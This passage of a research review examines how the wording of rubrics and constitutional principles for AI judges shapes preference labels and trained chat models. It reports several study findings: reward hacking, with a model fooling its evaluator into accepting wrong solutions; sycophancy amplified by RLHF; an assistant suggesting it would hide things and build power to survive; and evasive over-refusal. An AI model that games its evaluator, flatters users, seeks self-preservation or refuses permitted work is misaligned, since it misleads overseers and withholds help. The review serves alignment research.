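Detailed instructions alone raised the agreement rate by 1.3 points for summaries and 0.7 for harmlessness, and lowered it by 0.2 for helpfulness. Lee and colleagues don't report how many verdicts changed. If one in twenty did, chance would typically move the agreement rate by about 0.4 points, so the gain for summaries is probably real and the loss for helpfulness is probably due to chance.

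Lee and colleagues suggest that detailed instructions helped most with summaries because judging them is a more complex task. Another possible explanation is that only the short summary prompt used "better" without naming a criterion. With the short helpfulness prompt, the labeler already had to pick "the most helpful and honest response", and with the short harmlessness prompt, "the most harmful response".

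Worked examples raised agreement on harmlessness by 2.7 points, more than any other change to the short prompts. They may have helped by clearing up a contradiction in the prompt, which asked for the most harmful response but ended with "Preferred Response=". A judge could reasonably take that ending to mean the better response, but both examples showed the harmful response as the "preferred" one. On the other two tasks, examples mostly lowered agreement, and using eight cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%.

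Asking for reasoning helped with all three short prompts. On the helpfulness task, however, the judge was also asked to discuss the helpfulness and honesty of each response before choosing, so the gain may have come partly from being reminded of these criteria.

All these differences are small compared with the effect of changing the judge model. With the detailed prompt and reasoning, agreement on summaries was 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for the middle one and 62.7% for the smallest.

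### Did better agreement give a better model?

Lee and colleagues then trained two summarising models, one on labels from the short prompt (76.1% agreement) and the other on labels from the detailed prompt with reasoning (78.0%). People preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length.

That is a noticeable difference from a 1.9-point gain in agreement. But the two prompts also differed in whether they asked for reasoning, and reasoning alone had raised agreement about as much as detail alone, so the difference isn't evidence for detail in particular. Lee and colleagues also caution that they compared only two models.

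The preference models ranked in the opposite order. The one trained on the short prompt's labels matched 77.9% of held-out human choices, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the detailed prompt's labels. A developer who relied only on that test would have kept the short prompt and ended up with the chat model that people liked less.

### Naming a criterion and defining it

Detailed instructions can name the quality to judge or explain what it means. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) separated the two. Its judges scored single responses from 1 to 5 on eight datasets that had human scores for 34 criteria in total. The generic prompt mentioned only "the quality of the response". The next prompt added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality", and the full rubric added a definition and a description of what deserved each score.

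The table gives the correlation between the judges' scores and the human scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
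| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion helped every judge except Mistral. Also defining it added almost nothing for the two GPT models, made Phi-3 worse, and helped the two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, by more than 0.05. GPT-4 Turbo could apparently interpret "logicality" well enough without a definition.

Definitions were more useful for unusual criteria. On a dataset of stories with human scores for qualities such as relatedness, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.273 with the criterion's name and 0.340 with the full rubric. On a dataset of conversations about everyday topics, the corresponding correlations were 0.421, 0.426 and 0.426.

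Harmlessness showed one of the largest gains, with its correlation rising from 0.486 to 0.749 to 0.928. This result probably rests on very few examples, so it is not a strong argument for defining "harmless". A fourth method, which used no prompt, had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on the same criterion, which would be hard to believe in a large sample.

The fourth method used *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. On criteria about writing quality, Murugadoss and colleagues found that perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human scores, compared with 0.44 for prompted judges. Perplexity is calculated without asking the model a question, so high agreement with people on fluency or readability is weak evidence that a judge followed its instructions.

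These judges are all from 2024 or earlier, and they scored responses one at a time. Murugadoss and colleagues left comparisons between two responses for future work.

### Rubrics written for one request

A definition of "complete" applies to every request. A rubric for a single request can list what a complete answer to it would contain. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, compared the two using HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which physicians wrote criteria worth positive or negative points. Judges from the Qwen family scored a good and a bad response to each request under four conditions:

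- no rubric, only a single overall score;
- five broad criteria, such as accuracy and completeness;
- 37 narrower criteria, each shared by many requests;
- the physicians' criteria for that particular request.

Judges consistently identified the good response most often when they used the request-specific criteria. They also did better with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric, but Dhole does not claim this for the five broad criteria. Judges often decided that both responses met the coarser criteria, which produced many ties.

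Part of the advantage may come from how Dhole made the bad responses. Physicians had written the good ones, while a Qwen model wrote the bad ones by answering each request to fit rubrics for other, randomly chosen requests. Such a response is likely to be fluent and medically sensible but off the point, a fault that a request-specific rubric catches and a question about accuracy can miss. The answer format also differed, since the judge answered a separate yes-or-no question for every criterion when it had a rubric and gave a single score when it didn't.

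Request-specific rubrics also tell the judge what a good answer contains, as well as what "helpful" means. In one conversation, a user is in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit, and the physicians' criteria include arranging urgent transfer and naming warning signs such as heavy bleeding. Some of the improvement over a generic prompt therefore probably comes from the rubric supplying medical knowledge that the judge lacked.

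Model-written rubrics are often worse. When Dhole had Qwen3-14B write rubrics unaided, 56% of the physicians' criteria had no close counterpart in the rubrics it wrote. Showing it the physicians' rubrics for similar requests reduced this to 41%.

The model's unaided rubric for the woman in labour has another fault, which Dhole does not discuss. All five of its negative items describe *good* behaviour, so a judge that applied them as written would penalise careful answers. One item, for example, takes away five points if the response "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". In the version written with similar rubrics at hand, only one of the five negative items has this fault. If the error is common, it would help explain why the physicians' own responses averaged −0.035 under the unaided rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

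### When a rubric is worse than none

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a bad rubric can harm an LLM's judgments. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each request, checked each response against them one by one, and preferred the response with the higher total. The researchers tested this method on 350 JudgeBench pairs, where one answer is objectively better, and on 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena.

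| How GPT-4o judged | JudgeBench | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Rubric written from the request alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Rubric written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Refined rubric | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The rubric written from the request alone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 12 points on each test. An accuracy of 42.9% is below chance, but the criteria may not have favored the worse responses. Yes-or-no criteria can give two responses equal totals, and a tie may have counted as a failure. With the same kind of rubric, Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy fell by 16 points on JudgeBench and 10 on the Arena votes.

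To refine a rubric, the researchers had the model split any criterion that more than two of eight sample responses met, since it did little to tell responses apart. They discarded criteria that scored a weak model's answers above a strong model's, removed duplicates, and gave less weight to criteria whose results tended to match. The average rubric grew from about 7 criteria to about 20.

Not all of the resulting gain comes from better wording. Half of the sample responses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model than GPT-4o. On a hard mathematics problem, those samples may have contained the right answer, which the judge could then have read in the rubric.

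The reason for the reduced weights is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose that $m$ criteria are equally informative, and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. With equal weights, the bound that Shen and colleagues derive on the judge's error rate depends on the number of criteria only through

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

which is the number of independent criteria that would do as well. Twenty criteria with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.9 independent ones. If a judge answers "Is it thorough?", "Is it complete?" and "Does it cover the topic?" mostly from the same overall impression, a list of such questions adds length to the prompt and little else.

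Rubrics can also mislead a judge that would have been right without them. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested this in *C2* on pairs in which the wrong response was more polished than the right one. Two 8-billion-parameter models trained as judges used rubrics that their base models had written. GPT-5 graded each rubric from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared good and bad rubrics on the same 300 pairs.

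| Rubric | Judge based on Tulu 3 8B | Judge based on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Graded 4 or 5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Graded 1 or 2 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A random rubric has almost no effect on average because large effects in both directions cancel out. But GPT-5 based its grades partly on how well a rubric separated the chosen response from the rejected one, so a rubric could get a high grade by pointing to the right answer. The experiment shows that judges follow both good and bad rubrics, but it doesn't give developers a way to recognise a good rubric for a pair whose correct label they don't yet know.

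A likely cause, according to work reviewed in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), is that rubrics written by models tend to focus on surface features such as format and length. They tend to neglect unstated requirements, such as whether a task is feasible or safe. On 1,147 difficult pairs, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. Giving the model more computation to write its rubrics did not close the gap.

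### Signals in the text of a rubric

Bagaria and colleagues raise a different concern, that judges may respond to the wording of a criterion regardless of the response. They collected a small judge's yes-or-no verdicts on tens of thousands of HealthBench criteria and trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the criterion's text, without the conversation or the response. The classifier beat chance, scoring above 0.8 in some settings against a baseline of 0.5. It also beat chance on a smaller set of criteria for research questions.

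This would happen to some extent even with a perfect judge. Some criteria are easy to meet, such as advising the user to see a doctor, and others are hard, such as giving the correct dose of an uncommon drug. A teacher can guess from an exam question roughly how many students will get it right in the same way. Bagaria and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also tried reversing the criteria. A more direct test would be whether the text of a criterion predicts the judge's *mistakes*, measured against physicians' verdicts.

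The damage to preference labels depends on how the judge uses the rubric. If a criterion's wording makes the judge say "yes" to both responses, the points cancel, so the criterion is wasted but doesn't bias the label toward either response.

### How training pipelines changed the question

Chen and colleagues trace a broad shift from overall judgements to explicit criteria. Early RLHF mostly collected a single judgement of overall quality. In 2022, the judge in *Constitutional AI* applied one principle at a time.

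A year later, Lee and colleagues chose a separate prompt for each task, based on how well the resulting labels agreed with people's. The prompt for summaries defined the four qualities and included a request for reasoning. The prompt for helpful dialogue had one sentence about helpfulness and honesty, also with a request for reasoning, and the one for harmless dialogue had one sentence about harm and two worked examples. They kept the broad question for dialogue because it had produced the highest agreement.

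Request-specific rubrics then spread from evaluation into training, and in some recent systems the criteria change during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains models to write research reports and keeps adding negative rules as the model finds new ways to score well without doing the work. Another system writes new criteria by comparing the current model's responses with those of a reference model. Both methods are meant to keep the rubric useful once most responses satisfy the original items.

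The newest methods differ in how much of the decision they leave to the judge. Shen and colleagues have the judge answer about 20 yes-or-no questions on each response and derive the preference from a weighted sum of the answers, without asking the judge which response is better. Kawabata and Sugawara do have the judge compare the responses, but it first classifies the rubric as helpful or misleading and ignores the rubric if it seems misleading. This check raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 55.0% to 58.3% for the Tulu judge and from 74.7% to 78.5% for the Qwen judge.

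A developer who stores the rubric with the label records the criterion, which most older datasets leave out. The judge's reading of each item is still unrecorded, and the items can be as vague as the questions they replaced. Kawabata and Sugawara's checklists pair yes-or-no questions with headings such as "helpfulness" and "safety". *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of a shop assistant that invents a 60-day return period when the policy allows 30 days for electronics. A judge may still give this answer a high score if the rubric requires a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer but has no instruction to check it against the policy.

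Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that, for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some standard of quality with which the list's scores have no correlation. This is a worst case, and a fixed list may do well on a narrow task. But the proof explains why so much recent work generates new criteria for each request, despite the risk that a model will write them badly.

### Why the results differ

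Instructions can improve a label only if they change the judge's verdict. They will change few verdicts when the judge already interprets the criterion as intended, which is probably why definitions did so little for GPT-4 Turbo on familiar criteria. They should change more when the criterion is unusual or the rubric contains facts the judge doesn't know.

Judges may not follow detailed instructions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) reviews evidence that they often apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance. Detailed instructions can also be too narrow. *JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that a rubric confines attention to what its writer anticipated, whereas experienced evaluators recognise qualities that they would struggle to list. Asking which response is "better" leaves a judge free to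 consider those qualities.

Even a real improvement may not show up, because most tests measure agreement with people who were themselves asked a vague question. Suppose that new instructions change the verdict on a share $c$ of pairs, and that the new verdict is the intended one on a share $t$ of those. Each correction adds one right answer and each new mistake removes one, so the true gain is $c(2t-1)$. Now suppose that on the changed pairs the human label matches the intended verdict with probability $a$, whichever verdict that is. The gain in agreement is then

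$$c\,(2t-1)(2a-1).$$

If the instructions change 8% of verdicts and three quarters of the changes are corrections, the true gain is 4 points. With $a=0.63$, the rate at which Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own workers, only about 1 point would be visible, and with $a=0.5$ none would. If the human raters tended to use a criterion other than the intended one on these pairs, $a$ could fall below 0.5 and the improvement would look like a loss.

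The tiny differences that Lee and colleagues found on HH-RLHF are consistent with either no benefit from detailed instructions or a moderate one, since noisy human labels could hide a benefit. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. With rubrics written after seeing sample responses, its accuracy rose by 11 points where the right answer was objective and fell by 2 points on Arena votes. But Llama 3.1 405B did slightly worse on both with such rubrics, so noisy human labels can't be the whole explanation.

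A fairer test uses pairs whose correct label doesn't depend on anyone's reading of "better". *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, 2024) describes 419 such pairs, collected by hand. In each pair, one response follows the user's instruction and the other departs from it, sometimes in a more engaging tone that could mislead a careless judge. Combinations of model judge and prompt that had seemed similar in earlier tests performed differently on these pairs, and better prompts narrowed the gap between model judges and people.

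The harmlessness experiment by Lee and colleagues gives another reason not to assume that human labels are the best possible. Their judge agreed with the human labels on about 72% of pairs. But when new evaluators rated responses individually, they rated 88% harmless from the chat model trained on the judge's labels and 76% from the model trained on the human labels. If the judge had been wrong in every disagreement, its labels should have produced the worse model. But a flat refusal also counts as harmless on this measure, so some of the 12-point lead may reflect evasiveness.

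## What differently worded labels do to the trained model

*Constitutional AI* used 16 randomly drawn principles to produce harmlessness labels, about 11,400 for each principle. Most of the principles set similar standards, such as choosing the less harmful, more ethical or more polite response. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these labels and human helpfulness labels, then used that model to train a chat model.

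Training the chat model for too long made it harsh towards people who asked about sensitive subjects, or led it to add stock reassurance to its replies. When a user asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, one version condemned them at length and ended with "You are valid, valued, and cared for." A judge asked to pick the less harmful response has little reason to mark down either habit. Stronger condemnation may look more ethical and extra reassurance may look friendlier, so training can keep adding both.

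Bai and colleagues responded by rewriting some of the principles. Three of the final 16 include a warning against responses that sound preachy, accusatory or condescending, and they would have supplied about 34,000 labels. The researchers thought the change helped but give no figures and report no comparison with a model trained on the old wording.

*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* also offers only informal, qualitative observations about other labeling choices. It reports that mixing 16 principles made the preference model "notably more robust" than using one principle throughout, and that without clamping, a reasoning judge's labels led to more extreme responses.

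Crowdworkers evaluated the finished models, making 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 training snapshots. They rated the models trained on AI harmlessness labels significantly more harmless than those trained on human ones. The researchers tested the effect of using more principles only in an earlier stage, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own responses. More principles did not raise the harmlessness scores of the rewritten responses.

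The finished assistant was almost never evasive. But before the judge labelled anything, the assistant had already learned from rewritten responses that were rarely evasive, which makes it harder to attribute this to the labels.

### The same pairs under different principles

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran a better-controlled experiment at Anthropic to test whether one broad principle, doing what is best for humanity, could replace a list of specific ones.

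They chose five traits that a chat model might express in its responses: a desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity of its own. A language model wrote nearly 99,000 questions meant to bring out these traits, and a small chat model wrote two responses to each. A judge with 175 billion parameters then labelled the pairs under two sets of principles:

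- The *trait principles* were specific, with four for each trait. One asks, "Which of these responses indicates less of a desire for power and control?"
- The *humanity principles* were nine variations on the broad idea. One asks, "Which response from the AI assistant is less existentially risky for the human race?"

Kundu and colleagues trained a preference model on each set of labels. The questions, responses and judge were the same, so any difference between the two models must come from the principles. But the experiment compares a specific criterion with a broad one, so it cannot show what happens when two phrases mean the same thing. The broad criterion is also less broad than it sounds, because three of the nine humanity principles mention the AI's own interests, goals or desires, which point the judge towards the tested traits.

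The researchers tested both models on nine datasets, most with 1,000 questions. Each question had a harmless answer and a risky one, and they measured how often a model scored the harmless answer higher. The model trained on trait principles did slightly better on average, but the model trained on humanity principles nearly matched it on some traits. A stated desire for survival was the easiest trait for both kinds of model to detect.

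The humanity principles were weakest on self-identity questions, where they led the judge to the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With about 1,000 questions, that is clearly better than chance, but it would give a chat model only a faint signal. Kundu and colleagues suggest that an AI's sense of identity has little obvious connection to the good of humanity, so the principles gave the judge little basis for choosing.

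The specific principles for self-identity were not much clearer, and a judge could reasonably pick different winners under them. Under one, the judge picks the response that shows "greater belief in the continuity of identity", and under another, the one that avoids implying a persistent identity over time. Under a third, the judge picks the response that best fits the views of Derek Parfit, a philosopher who argued that personal identity matters less than people suppose.

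The model trained on broad humanity principles judged ordinary harm better than the one trained on trait principles. The test used 500 comparisons in which four crowdworkers had agreed on the more harmless response. Among models trained on trait principles, larger ones were better at spotting the traits but worse at this test.

Another version, trained with humanity principles on a wider range of questions, beat a preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both its questions and its principles were different, so the principles alone don't explain its advantage.

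### Why the same labels worked only in the largest model

Kundu and colleagues also trained smaller preference models on the same labels. With 52 billion parameters, the model trained on trait principles detected a desire for survival or power and a taste for risk reasonably well, but did poorly on the other traits. Performance improved sharply at 175 billion parameters. The humanity principles worked on these traits only at the largest size.

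Every model learned from the same labels, so the judge's reading of the principles cannot explain this jump. The smaller models apparently could not learn the distinction the judge had drawn. With no sizes tested between 52 and 175 billion parameters, it's unclear whether the improvement was sudden or merely steep. The sizes are also specific to 2023. A year later, Pitis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter preference model that followed stated criteria almost perfectly.

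Which model wrote the responses also mattered. Pairs from a model with 6.4 billion parameters produced better preference models than pairs from models with 22 or 175 billion. The researchers tentatively suggest that a small model's two responses often differ in meaning, while a large model's differ mainly in phrasing. If neither response expresses a desire for power, a principle about power gives the judge no basis for choosing, and the label may reflect a preference about style.

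### From the preference model to the assistant

Kundu and colleagues then trained three chat models with reinforcement learning. All three started from the same partly trained assistant and used the same training requests, but the preference models that scored them differed in several ways.

| | Standard constitution | Humanity principles plus helpfulness labels | Humanity principles only |
|---|---|---|---|
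| Requests behind the AI labels | Attempts to provoke harm | Questions about AI traits | Questions about AI traits |
| Form of the AI labels | Clamped to 40–60% | Hard | Soft |
| Human helpfulness labels | 97,706 | 97,706 | None |
| Helpfulness, judged by people | Similar to the next model | Similar to the standard model | Fell steadily |
| Harmlessness, judged by people | Slightly ahead | Nearly as harmless | Level with the standard model at first, then worse |
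| Harm, predicted by a model | Highest | Lower | Lowest |

The most encouraging result is in the middle column, where the assistant was nearly as harmless as the standard one even though its preference model had no labels from attempts to provoke harm. But wording was not the only thing that differed, as the top three rows show.

Whether labels are clamped or hard could matter a great deal. A label clamped to 60% has a target score gap of only $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.41$, whereas a hard label has no finite target. The standard model's harmlessness labels may therefore have carried less weight against its helpfulness labels than the humanity labels did in the middle column.

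The assistant trained only on humanity labels became evasive. Early in training, it picked immortality when a user asked it to choose between immortality and limitless power. By step 250, it replied that it couldn't answer questions about preferences. Later, its replies often began with "I am not designed to". Kundu and colleagues blame the lack of helpfulness labels, and the assistant trained with those labels avoided the problem.

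Even after training, the wording of an evaluation question can reverse a ranking. This evasive assistant was either the safest or the worst, depending on the question. Crowdworkers were again told to penalise evasion, so its harmlessness score fell, but the model that predicts absolute harm gave it the best score of the three.

The humanity principles also changed how the assistants talked about themselves. One test question was what the model would do if others might take away something essential to its survival. The standard assistant suggested hiding the thing and building its own power. The assistant trained on humanity and helpfulness labels said it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

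Across 65 such questions, both assistants trained on humanity principles expressed much less desire for power and self-preservation. The preference model trained on trait principles scored the answers, so the results measure success by the standard of those principles. Because the researchers had picked questions that an earlier assistant repeatedly answered badly, the results don't show how often the assistants would express these traits in ordinary use.

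The same two assistants answered "No" to almost every yes-or-no question about personality and beliefs. They rejected both a statement and its opposite because they would not express a view. Kundu and colleagues concluded that such questions were not very useful for evaluating the assistants.

### Who decides what is best for humanity?

Kundu and colleagues raise the main objection to their own method, which is that a developer who writes "best for humanity" leaves the judge to decide what that means. They expect the judge's answer to depend on its training data in poorly understood ways, and to vary by culture, language and era. It could also favour some groups over others. An assistant might appear reliably harmless and still fail unpredictably in a case that a specific rule would have covered.

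*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) supports part of this concern. In its experiments, different model judges applied the same principles to the same pairs of responses. When two judges agreed that a principle was relevant, they agreed on which response it favoured 72.2% of the time. A single judge agreed with itself across repeated runs 80.5% of the time, so changing the judge added about 8 percentage points of disagreement. A revised method produced less ambiguous principles but did not make the results significantly more stable.

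These figures show that even ordinary principles can be interpreted in different ways. A longer list of principles reduces that ambiguity but doesn't remove it, as the self-identity principles illustrate. The figures don't measure agreement about "best for humanity", because the principles behind them came from an automated search through preference labels.

A long list of specific principles is easier for developers to inspect and correct. If a judge rewards the wrong response under "less of a desire for power", a developer can find the labels that principle produced and reword the principle. Under a broad principle about what is good for humanity, the labels with that mistake are mixed in with all the others. Kundu and colleagues accept that detailed constitutions still give finer control over particular harms, and they see a use for both detailed and broad principles.

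### Two constitutions for one small model

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two constitutions of ten principles each. One came from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which infers principles from preference labels. The other came from the paper's own method, *Grounded Constitutional AI*, which uses people's reasons for their choices and their general statements about how AI should behave.

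Most of the inferred principles are about presentation, for example "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer." The grounded list includes some of these, but it also includes principles about avoiding false or harmful information and acting impartially.

Bell and colleagues used DPO to train a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, on each constitution. Each version's training data consisted of nearly 4,000 pairs of responses to requests designed to elicit unsafe behaviour. GPT-4.1-mini labelled each pair by applying one randomly chosen principle. The researchers then read each version's responses to 100 requests from the same source and recorded the responses' themes.

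| Measure | Grounded constitution | Inferred constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test, accuracy | 62.4% | 62.1% |
| Social bias test, accuracy | 42.3% | 42.7% |
| Responses that reduced harm or redirected the user | 75% | 37% |
| Responses with harmful or violent suggestions | 11% | 37% |
| Responses with discriminatory content | 0% | 6% |

The two versions perform almost the same on the standard tests, so a developer who checked only those tests would have missed the large difference in how they respond to dangerous requests. With 100 responses from each version, the gap in harmful suggestions is very unlikely to be due to chance.

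One inferred principle favours the response that "Directly answers the user's specific request." This makes sense for most requests, but all the training requests were attempts to elicit unsafe behaviour. If one response complied and the other declined, the principle would favour the one that complied. No principle in the grounded constitution favours compliance so plainly.

Differences between the two trained versions can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the principles also guided an earlier stage. A model used them to criticise and rewrite 2,000 responses, and Mistral-7B was trained on the rewritten text before DPO. The two versions could therefore already have been writing different responses before GPT-4.1-mini compared any. Isolating the effect of the labels would require giving both versions the same early training and the same response pairs.

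The bias results also contrast with *Collective Constitutional AI*, in which the public's principles led to a less biased model. Those principles emphasized impartiality and accessibility more than the developer's did. Over half of them encouraged a good quality, while the developer's list focused more on bad ones. *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024) estimates that the two lists shared only about half their concepts and values.

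### Adding a request for the truth

Changing the wording can also affect a preference model after training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). *Sycophancy* here means matching a user's views at the expense of the truth.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, where workers had picked the more "helpful and honest" response. Even though the workers had been asked for honesty, agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response won. Truthful responses were also more likely to win.

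The researchers then used the preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023, in *best-of-N selection*. A chat model writes $N$ responses to a request, and the preference model picks the one it scores highest. Larger values of $N$ select more strongly for high scores, but the chat model doesn't change.

For comparison, they kept the labels and the preference model's weights the same but put an extra exchange at the start of each conversation. In it, the user asks for an honest answer and adds, "Please ignore any mistakes or misconceptions that I have," and the assistant agrees.

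The extra exchange consistently led to less sycophantic selections. As $N$ rose to 32, the ordinary preference model's selections became less sycophantic on two of the three measures, but they remained more sycophantic than those made with the extra exchange. When Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this preference model with reinforcement learning, two kinds of sycophancy increased. Some sycophancy was present before this training, so the preference model was not the only source.

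In a harder test, a chat model instructed to agree with the user wrote 4,096 responses to each of 266 common misconceptions. For the most difficult misconceptions, the ordinary preference model selected a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. A perfect selector would still have done so about 25% of the time, presumably because in those cases none of the responses was truthful. Across all the misconceptions, adding the request for honesty improved the selections somewhat, but they were still far from perfect.

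So the preference model had learned something about truthfulness that it did not fully use by default. This suggests that stating the criterion when scoring responses can correct some of the effect of a vague question. It doesn't show what would have happened if the original raters had answered a different question. The extra exchange also changes the user's request, and agreeing with a mistake is less helpful to someone who has just asked for corrections.

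### When training shrinks a change in the labels

The effect of a difference in wording can largely disappear before it reaches the chat model, because random changes in verdicts tend to cancel out and mixing several prompts weakens the influence of each one's quirks.

Suppose 15 of 16 principles leave a judge evenly split between a preachy response and a plain one, while the last principle gives the preachy response a probability of 0.9. If the developer used only the last principle, the target score gap would be $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.2$. With all 16 drawn equally often, the average soft label is $(15\times 0.5+0.9)/16=0.525$, and the gap shrinks to 0.10. This may be why Bai and colleagues found that mixed principles made the preference model more robust.

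Kundu and colleagues suggest applying every principle to every pair and averaging the results, but they did not try it because of the cost. With soft labels, this would give the same average over a large dataset as drawing principles at random, so the main benefit would be less noise in each pair's label.

Averaging doesn't correct a tendency that all the principles share. If the judge prefers the preachy response with a probability of 0.6 under each of the 16 principles, the average is also 0.6. The judge can therefore fail to penalise the same fault, such as lecturing, under all 16 ways of asking for the less harmful response.

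Soft labels also limit the effect of rewording on near-ties. If a new wording moves a judge's probability of preferring one response from 0.49 to 0.51, the soft label hardly changes, but the hard label reverses.

### When training makes it grow

Reinforcement learning can turn a small but consistent tendency into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain why. With the drift penalty $\beta$ introduced earlier, the ideal result of training is

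$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Let $g$ be 1 when a response shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 otherwise. Shapira and colleagues prove that the frequency of that behaviour changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}.$$

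The behaviour becomes more common if responses that show it tend to have higher exponential weights than the other responses the model was already giving. If the model never showed the behaviour, or always did, its frequency can't change.

A simple case connects this result to the labels. Suppose every response is either cautious or direct, and the preference model learns only that distinction. Let $s$ be the share of cautious responses before training, $s'$ the share afterwards, and $p$ the average label in favour of the cautious response. Combining the formula for the ideal result with the Bradley-Terry score gap gives

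$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the earlier invented test of 1,000 pairs, changing "less harmful" to "safer" moved a net 32 verdicts towards caution, and changing it to "more harmless" moved a net 3. The table is for a case where "less harmful" split the labels evenly and 20% of the chat model's responses were cautious before training.

| Question behind the labels | Labels favouring caution | Cautious responses after training, $\beta=1$ | Cautious responses after training, $\beta=0.1$ |
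|---|---|---|---|
| "Less harmful" | 50.0% | 20% | 20% |
| "More harmless" | 50.3% | 20% | 22% |
| "Safer" | 53.2% | 22% | 47% |

With a strong drift penalty, neither change of wording has much effect. With a weak one, "safer" more than doubles the share of cautious responses, even though it changed only 6% of the verdicts. Bell and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ for DPO, but real training usually stops before reaching the ideal result, and a real preference model scores many qualities at once. The table therefore shows how a small change in the labels can grow into a larger change in the model, but it can't predict the size of that change in practice.

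More training can reverse a change. Suppose half of a model's responses correct a user's mistake and the other half agree with it. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 95% score 0 and 5% are so persuasive that they score 4, for an average of 0.2. At $\beta=2$, agreement falls from 50% to 44% because corrections usually score higher. At $\beta=1$, which corresponds to more training, agreement rises to 58% because the few persuasive responses gain so much weight. Shapira and colleagues warn that such reversals can happen. A short trial can therefore make a judgement prompt look safer than it is.

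As training continues, the chat model also starts producing responses unlike those the judge labelled. *EvoRS* (2026) cites evidence that a preference model's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't guarantee useful scores once the chat model has changed. The reassuring boilerplate in *Constitutional AI* and the repeated "I am not designed to" in the later experiment may both have arisen this way.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model trained on problems with known answers, whose reward depended on how an evaluator answered fixed questions about its solutions. At first the model's accuracy improved. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write formulaic reasoning that led the evaluator to say "Yes" to wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 1% of the problems prevented the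 collapse.

Questions about helpfulness and harm rarely have reference answers. For conversations, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) instead uses a judge to check each reply against a list of penalties, which grows as new unwanted patterns appear during training. One penalty covers replies that ask several questions at once, which the preference model had been rewarding. Scores on a separate test stayed high during training with these penalties.
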